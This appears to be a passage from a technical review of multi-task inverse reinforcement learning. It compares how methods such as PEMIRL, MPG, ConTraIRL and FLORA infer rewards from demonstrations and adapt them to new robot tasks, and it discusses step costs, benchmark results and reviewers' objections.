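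A common solution is to keep the task-specific part g small by penalizing its square, which makes the shared reward R₀ the average of the tasks' rewards. If all the corridor experts lose 10 points for stepping on a wet patch, R₀ includes the full 10-point loss, as intended. But R₀ also averages their goals. With equal numbers of left-seekers and right-seekers, it gives 2.5 points to each end. With three left-seekers for every right-seeker, it gives 3.75 to the left and 1.25 to the right. The shared reward therefore depends on which experts happened to provide the demonstrations, and it may include a preference that none of them has.

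*Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) combined such a split with AIRL. Its demonstrators pursue the same goal with different strategies, as table-tennis players do when they return a ball with different strokes. Each strategy has its own reward network, and all the strategies share a task network. A penalty keeps the strategy rewards small so that what they have in common moves into the task network. In two simulated tasks, this method recovered the task reward better than AIRL. The averaging problem is less serious here than in the corridor because the demonstrators have the same goal.

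*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, by Glazer and colleagues, reverses the roles. The designer supplies the specific part, a simple task reward, and the shared part is an unknown "common-sense" reward for behaving acceptably during any task. Since g is known, u can no longer move between the two parts.

Glazer and colleagues first learned the common-sense reward from a single task. The agent trained alongside the reward behaved as intended, but new agents trained on the finished reward didn't, which was the same failure Gleave and Habryka had found. When Glazer and colleagues learned one common-sense reward from several tasks at once, new agents did behave as intended, probably because a reward that has to guide several policies can't adapt to the peculiarities of one.

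This makes the reward more useful, but it is a weaker result than recovering the true reward. If the dynamics stay the same, a shaped version of the common-sense reward would train new agents to behave identically.

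## How quickly does a learned reward adapt to a new task?

A learned reward can differ from the true one and still save a lot of work on a new task. How much it saves depends on which of four costs one counts:

- demonstrations of the new task
- updates to the reward itself, such as gradient steps
- environment steps, in which a new policy practises on the reward
- meta-training, which happens once and can serve many new tasks

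The term "few-shot" refers only to the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues give enough detail to work out all four costs for PEMIRL, in two tests where the surroundings change after the demonstration:

| Cost | Maze with a shifted barrier | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of the new task | 1 | 1 |
| Updates to the reward | 0 | 0 |
| Steps to train a new policy | 5.4 million | 18 million |
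| The same with the true reward | 4 million | 15 million |
| Meta-training steps, before the change | 32 million | 13.8 million |

PEMIRL takes the inferred task as an input to its reward, so it can adapt without updating the reward itself. Gradient-based methods have to update the reward for the new task. For example, Wang and colleagues' lane-changing method ran ten rounds of updates on the new driving style.

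Most of the work on a new task is therefore practice. A new policy needed 35% more steps with the inferred reward than with the true one in the maze, and 20% more on the ant. A simulator can run millions of steps quickly, but a real robot that takes 20 steps a second would have to practise for 75 hours without a break to complete 5.4 million.

Meta-training requires far fewer steps per task when it is shared across many new tasks. A single new maze task takes 37.4 million steps in total, whereas 30 new tasks take about 6.5 million each. Learning a reward adds relatively few steps to meta-training, since Meta-InfoGAIL, an imitation method that Yu and colleagues built for comparison, also needed 28 million in the maze and 12 million on the ant.

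### One demonstration in familiar surroundings

Yu and colleagues first tested PEMIRL in four simulated domains without changing the environment. They gave each method one demonstration of a test task and ran the policy from meta-training, so adapting to the new task required no environment steps. In Point Maze, a point moves around a barrier to a goal. In Ant, a four-legged robot walks forwards or backwards. In Sweeper, a robot arm sweeps an object to a goal position, and in Sawyer Pusher, a robot arm pushes a mug to a goal position. Ant has only two tasks, while the other domains each have 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks.

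Meta-IL copies the demonstrated actions and also supplies PEMIRL's initial inference network. Meta-InfoGAIL adds a discriminator to Meta-IL. The table gives average returns over five runs.

| Method | Point Maze | Ant | Sweeper | Sawyer Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.21 | 968.80 | −50.86 | −23.36 |
| PEMIRL | −7.37 | 846.18 | −74.17 | −27.16 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.66 | 871.93 | −87.06 | −27.56 |
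| Meta-IL | −6.68 | 218.53 | −89.02 | −28.13 |
| AIRL, no task variable | −18.15 | 127.61 | −152.78 | −51.56 |
| Random actions | −51.39 | −55.65 | −259.71 | −106.88 |

PEMIRL roughly matches the imitation methods. It does better in Sweeper, but in the other three domains it differs from Meta-InfoGAIL by no more than the variation between runs. All three methods with a task variable do better than plain AIRL. The experiment therefore shows that one demonstration is enough to select a suitable behaviour, but it gives no reason to learn a reward, because imitation does about as well.

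### One demonstration, then a change

A learned reward becomes useful when the demonstrated behaviour stops working. Yu and colleagues tested this with two changes that leave the goal the same. In Point-Maze-Shift, the barrier moves from left to right after the demonstration, and in the other test, an ant's two front legs are disabled and shortened.

They compared running the old policy with the inferred task (policy generalisation) to training a new policy on the inferred reward (reward adaptation).

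| What acts in the changed surroundings | Point-Maze-Shift | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Old Meta-IL policy | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| Old Meta-InfoGAIL policy | −29.40 | −51.08 |
| Old PEMIRL policy | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| New policy on AIRL's reward | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| New policy on Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator | −29.72 | −38.73 |
| New policy on PEMIRL's reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |

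The old policies still head for the right side of the maze, where the barrier now is. Yu and colleagues' videos show the point controlled by Meta-IL stuck against it. PEMIRL's old policy does no better than the others, so PEMIRL's advantage comes entirely from retraining. Retraining closes 84% of the gap between PEMIRL's old policy and the expert in the maze, and 53% in the ant task.

On the ant, the new policy takes 18 million steps to train, only 20% more than with the true reward, but it earns just 46% of the expert's return. Single-task AIRL achieved 41% in Fu and colleagues' version of this test, so inferring the task from a demonstration apparently did little harm to performance.

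The other rewards in the table had little chance of success, because plain AIRL averages the tasks and Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator ends up nearly constant. A NeurIPS reviewer of Yu and colleagues' paper pointed out that none of the baselines was properly equipped for this test, but accepted that there was little alternative if PEMIRL was the first method of its kind. The comparison shows that a reward conditioned on the task is useful here, but not that PEMIRL learns one better than another method would.

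### What the added experiments answer

The reviewers raised several other doubts about the evaluation. The published paper deals with some of them:

| Objection | Response in the published paper |
|---|---|
| No figures for how long a new task takes | Step counts for both changed environments |
| The latent variable may need the correct number of dimensions | A test with one, three and five dimensions |
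| Every environment is deterministic | A test in a maze with noisy movement |
| Test tasks are probably close to training tasks | None |
| The ant has only two tasks | None |
| The dynamics never vary during training | None |
| Would more demonstrations of the same test task help? | None |

Both added tests use Point-Maze-Shift. In the test of latent size, the scores for the three settings were within about five points of each other. The default version's score also differs by about five points between these ablations (−14.13) and the main experiment (−9.04), and Yu and colleagues don't explain why. The scores therefore don't show that one dimension is best, but all three settings clearly beat the old Meta-IL policy's −28.61.

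To test the effect of noise, Yu and colleagues added a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm to each movement in a 60 by 100 cm maze. PEMIRL scored −17.39 and Meta-IL −30.58. The noise lowered PEMIRL's score by about three points compared with the ablations' default. This answers the reviewer for mild noise, but a single maze can't show how well the method works when chance strongly affects where an action leads.

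The objection about similar tasks is more serious, because it concerns what counts as a new task. If the 100 training goals were placed at random across the whole maze, the nearest one would be about 4 cm from a test goal on average, so an inference network could do well by interpolating between goals it had already seen. The ant experiment doesn't test generalisation to new tasks, because the demonstration only has to indicate forwards or backwards, and both directions occur in training.

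Another reviewer suspected that training with fixed dynamics gave PEMIRL an unfair advantage. If the barrier had also moved during training, a policy with a context variable might have learned to handle the change without any reward. SMILe's walker experiment gives this some support, because its policies adapted to varied physics from one demonstration. But in Point-Maze-Shift the demonstration comes before the change, so it can't show where the barrier will be. A policy could generalise only if it also observed the barrier's new position or found it by moving around.

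### Varying the dynamics as well as the goal

More recently, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, varied both the dynamics and the goal. They trained on some pairings and tested on new combinations of the same dynamics and goals. For example, the training data might include a damaged robot running slowly and an intact one running fast, and the test would be a damaged robot running fast.

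The method learns two representations of each state, one for the dynamics and one for the goal. The reward measures how closely the agent's states resemble expert states with the same dynamics and, separately, expert states with the same goal. Both comparisons use expert states from the same phase of the task, such as standing, walking or running.

In four simulated locomotion environments, ConTraIRL reached 93% to 97% of the expert's return on new pairings of goals and dynamics. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) presents an earlier method that learns a single representation shared by several source tasks. That method reached 50% to 57%. When the goal stayed fixed and only the dynamics varied, both methods reached at least 96%, so ConTraIRL's separate representations of goals and dynamics matter mainly when both change.

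SFM, an imitation method that learns no explicit reward, reached between 88% and 90% on the new pairings. This partly supports the reviewer's suspicion that varied training conditions would narrow the gap between reward learning and imitation. However, SFM also practises in the target environment, unlike PEMIRL's imitation baselines.

ConTraIRL also depends heavily on data from the target task. Gui and colleagues normally gave it a random 20% of the states in one target trajectory. They then reduced this share in the half-cheetah environment:

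| Share of the target trajectory | Return as a share of the expert's |
|---|---|
| 20% | 95% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 5% | 27% |
| 0% | 4% |

Even 20% is less than the full demonstration that PEMIRL requires. But ConTraIRL also needs the environment to supply labels for the dynamics, the goal and the phase, which PEMIRL does not need. ConTraIRL trains on the target task from the beginning, so adding a later task would mean repeating the joint training. The main comparison did not include PEMIRL.

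### Learning one target task without the other environments

PEMIRL's meta-training has to run a policy on every training task, but recordings of many tasks are often available without access to the environments where they were made. For instance, a company might have recordings of robots cleaning a hundred kitchens but be unable to rebuild those kitchens for practice. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, July 2026) deals with this case. The learner gets a few demonstrations of one target task and many of related tasks, but it can practise only on the target task.

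Liu and Zhang tested their method, Multitask discriminator Proximity-Guided IRL (MPG), on nine tasks. In Maze2D, the agent starts at a random position and must reach one of four coloured balls. In Block Stacking, a robot arm must put a purple block on a blue one, and the blocks start in random positions. The other seven tasks, such as opening a drawer or pulling a lever, come from a robot manipulation benchmark called FactorWorld. The positions of the object, table and arm vary between episodes, and the scenes include irrelevant objects.

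The learner had between 2 and 25 demonstrations of the target task. It also had 200 demonstrations of each related task, with three related tasks in Maze2D and Block Stacking and ten in FactorWorld.

### MPG's two rewards

MPG's reward includes d(s, a), the output of the discriminator described earlier, which gives a useful signal near the expert's behaviour. But if the arm drops a block in a place no expert ever visits, the discriminator classifies every action as non-expert and so offers little help in recovering.

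The other part supplies this help. A network p(s) estimates how far a state is from the states in the target demonstrations, measured in steps. Liu and Zhang call this value proximity, although it grows with distance. They train p to be as large as possible on states the policy visits, subject to two constraints:

p(s) = 0 for every expert state

p(s_t) ≤ p(s_{t+1}) + ζ for every step the policy takes

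ζ is the cost of one step. Suppose the agent has once gone from state X to state Y and then to an expert state. The constraints limit p(Y) to ζ and p(X) to 2ζ. If it later finds a direct route from X to an expert state, the limit on p(X) falls to ζ. Raising p as far as the constraints allow therefore gives the length of the shortest route among the steps the policy has tried. In practice, MPG replaces the constraints with penalties, so they hold only approximately. It also adds states to the expert set when the discriminator is confident enough about the policy's step.

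The complete reward for a step from s_t to s_{t+1} is

d(s_t, a_t) + λ × [p(s_t) − p(s_{t+1})]

With Liu and Zhang's settings of λ = 100 and ζ = 0.001, an agent receives a reward of about 0.1 for moving one step closer to the expert's states. If it strays ten steps away, it loses about 1 in total reward and regains it by returning.

The second term has the form of a shaping term with potential −λp and γ = 1. The intermediate terms would cancel exactly if p were fixed and returns were undiscounted, but p keeps changing during training. The comparison with shaping is a deduction, not part of Liu and Zhang's argument.

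### MPG against PEMIRL and AIRL

The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs. "Best alternative" is the highest score among the nine other methods on that task.

| Task | PEMIRL | Multi-task AIRL | Best alternative | MPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 15.4% | 42.9% | 96.0% | 94.1% |
| Block Stacking | 0.7% | 9.1% | 25.9% | 61.6% |
| Open drawer | 34.2% | 25.3% | 66.4% | 94.1% |
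| Lock door | 15.4% | 33.0% | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Unlock door | 7.1% | 32.6% | 61.4% | 78.6% |
| Slide plate back | 13.3% | 19.3% | 35.5% | 63.9% |
| Open door | 4.5% | 26.4% | 50.2% | 97.0% |
| Pull lever | 5.9% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 93.2% |
| Press button behind wall | 2.5% | 23.4% | 69.0% | 90.5% |
| Average | 11.0% | 26.1% | 56.5% | 81.2% |

The 56.5% in the "best alternative" column combines the best results of several methods. The best individual baseline, a policy conditioned on a demonstration and trained by behavioural cloning without a reward, averaged 40.7%. With so few demonstrations, copying the expert was apparently easier than inferring a reliable reward with the older methods.

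Some of MPG's advantages are uncertain. On the door-locking task, it leads by 5.6 points, but its 95% confidence interval extends almost 32 points either way, so the lead is weak evidence that it performs better. But on opening doors and pulling levers, its success rate varied by only a few points and was more than 40 points above the best alternative.

The AIRL baseline used the same type of demonstration-conditioned discriminator as MPG and trained on the same mismatched pairs of steps and demonstrations, so those pairs alone can't explain the 55-point difference. Liu and Zhang's ablations suggest that MPG's discriminator and distance term both contribute, since the combined reward did better than either alone. Without the demonstrations of other tasks, MPG did about as well as the distance term alone in most environments.

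More demonstrations of the target task helped up to a point. On the door-locking task, success rose as their number increased from 5 to 25. With 200 demonstrations, MPG averaged 85% across five tasks, compared with 70% for three older methods, so its advantage is smaller when data are plentiful. In Block Stacking, increasing the number of related tasks from two to four improved the results, but increasing it from four to eight did not.

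### How much the 11% says about PEMIRL

Liu and Zhang fix the number of training steps, so PEMIRL has to divide them among all the tasks, while MPG uses all of them on the target. If PEMIRL trained equally on all 11 tasks of a FactorWorld experiment, the target would get about 9% of the steps. The other 91% would be wasted for someone who needs only one task, though someone who needs thirty could share the training across them. The benchmark covers only one target at a time, so it measures PEMIRL partway through a long training process rather than how well the finished reward adapts.

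PEMIRL had two other disadvantages. The other methods' policies started from a cloned policy and kept a cloning loss during training. Liu and Zhang did not start PEMIRL this way because, they argued, cloning can't pretrain a policy that depends on an inferred variable. But Yu and colleagues' Meta-IL is a cloned policy of this kind, so cloning could probably have pretrained PEMIRL's policy too. The FactorWorld tasks also differ in their dynamics, whereas PEMIRL's derivation assumes that all tasks share them. Liu and Zhang did help PEMIRL by doubling the width of its networks and balancing the sampling so that the target task got enough training.

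Liu and Zhang also defined the problem setting, chose the tasks and adapted the baselines, so the benchmark fits their method well. This doesn't invalidate the results, and tuning alone is unlikely to explain the large gaps on several tasks. An independent comparison would be more convincing, particularly if it gave PEMIRL enough steps to finish meta-training and then tested the methods on many new tasks.

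PEMIRL's reward was designed to train new policies from scratch, but Liu and Zhang state that MPG's finished reward can't do this. MPG trains its discriminator and distance function alongside one policy, and it would have to learn the reward again if someone moved the barrier in a maze. It needs no meta-training, but it has to update its reward throughout training, and Liu and Zhang say it still requires a fairly large number of environment steps.

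### Adapting by estimating a few weights

Tran and colleagues reduce the resources needed to adapt in a different way, without a simulator. Their method pools recordings of many agents and assumes that the agents' policies share a simple structure. For each state and action, it expresses the log-odds of choosing that action over a reference action as a weighted sum of k functions. All agents share these functions, but each has its own weights.

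The method also assumes that, in every state, the average reward under a fixed set of action probabilities is known. This rules out shaping and makes an agent's reward a linear function of the logarithm of its policy. The program can therefore compute the reward for each of the k shared functions once, then combine these rewards using each agent's weights. For a new agent, it estimates only k weights from the agent's recorded choices. This shortcut ignores a small nonlinear correction. Predicting the agent's behavior in a new environment still requires planning.

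Tran and colleagues tested this on simulated driving, navigation through four rooms, and a recommender system. Increasing the number of agents from 8 to 128 made the calculation only about 1.8 times as long, whereas the time for methods that treat each agent separately grew roughly in proportion. With 128 agents and 500 recorded decisions from each, they measured how well the learned rewards correlated with the true ones in states that the agent itself had never visited but others had:

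| Domain | Shared functions | Each agent separately |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Recommender | 0.78 | 0.18 |

Tran and colleagues built the true rewards from four hidden preferences, which suits a method that looks for a few shared dimensions. The results show that the method scales well, but all 128 agents were in the data from the start, so the experiment doesn't test an agent who arrives after training with only a few recorded decisions. The researchers left PEMIRL out of the comparison because it requires interaction with a simulator.

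### Asking people about one feature at a time

Demonstrations show what someone wants only indirectly. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, ask people directly. In their example, a robot carries things around a kitchen, and its distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. Multi-task methods might learn separate rewards for the hot and cold stove. *Context Matters* argues that the person's preference for safety is the same in both cases, and that the context only changes how important the distance is.

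They therefore learn a calibrated feature for each quantity the reward depends on. Each calibrated feature takes the ordinary feature, such as distance from the stove, and the full state, and outputs an adjusted value between 0 and 1. When the stove is cold, the value should be the same at every distance, but when it is hot, the value should rise as the robot moves away.

The program asks a person questions in two stages. To learn a calibrated feature, it shows the person two states and asks which one respects that feature better, or whether they are equivalent. For example, a robot close to a cold stove and a robot far from it should count as equivalent. Once the program has learned the features, it asks which of two states the person prefers overall and uses the answers to learn how to weight the features. When the person's preferences change, such as when they start to care more about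 speed than about safety, the program only has to repeat the second stage.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method with simulated answers to preference questions in three tabletop environments, where a robot arm carries a block, a cup or a utensil. The context was the stove's heat plus the block's weight, the cup's fullness or the utensil's sharpness. They measured how often the learned reward ranked two states correctly under ten preferences new to the program. The method needed a tenth as many questions as multi-task learning to reach the same accuracy. With only five to ten questions, it was up to 15% more accurate than multi-task learning.

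The savings apply to the second stage, after the program had already asked 100 questions about features when context affected one feature, or 300 when it affected three. The multi-task baselines received the same number of preliminary questions but divided them among up to 50 training preferences, which left only two questions per preference in the one-feature experiment. In that experiment, the program was also told which feature depended on context. Its lead over the baselines was smaller when all three features depended on context.

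Twelve people then taught the system their own preferences about a robot carrying utensils. Their ratings of the learned features improved with more questions and levelled off between 50 and 100 questions per feature. Six participants shared a general preference about how far a sharp utensil should stay from a person, but the other six had five different variations of it, so what one person taught the robot would not suit everyone.

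This approach requires people's time instead of meta-training. Each session lasted 70 to 90 minutes and covered two features, plus a practice round. The method needs interpretable features from the start, because people could not otherwise answer such questions. It also had difficulty learning that a feature is irrelevant in some contexts, such as the distance to a stove that is switched off. The experiments measured the accuracy of the rewards but did not train policies on them, so they did not measure how many environment steps a new task would take.

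### Borrowing knowledge from pretrained models

Other work from 2026 replaces demonstrations of related tasks with models already trained on text and images. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) learn a reward from five video demonstrations of a task such as opening a box. Their method, FLORA, tracks points on the gripper and the objects, and a language model writes a short program that turns these movements into a measure of progress. A separate optimiser then tunes the numbers in the program, and no step requires the robot to practise.

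FLORA uses the program as the potential in a shaping term and adds milestones to that term, so that dropping an object near the end doesn't erase all credit for earlier progress. In tests with a real robot arm, the same reward worked without retraining when the position, the camera angle or the object changed. However, FLORA assumes that the environment reports whether the robot succeeded. The demonstrations help the robot reach a known goal faster, whereas PEMIRL has to infer the goal.

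*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer a demonstrator's intent from the contrast between preferred and non-preferred behaviour. When the robot meets a new object, the system looks for a training state that is equivalent given that intent and applies the reward learned for it. In four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this worked better than matching states by appearance or by general similarity of meaning. Like FLORA, GIFT doesn't retrain the reward for a new variant.

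*RoboReward* (2026) aims to build a single reward model for many tasks and robots. It evaluates 22 vision-language models, which process images together with text, on how well they score a robot's progress at the end of an episode. Xu, Sun and colleagues object that such general models need large-scale pretraining and then fine-tuning for each task, which can take eight hours on a powerful graphics card. They add that *RoboReward*'s scores come in discrete levels, while FLORA gives a continuous signal throughout the movement. When a score arrives only at the end, the policy has to learn by trial and error which earlier actions helped.
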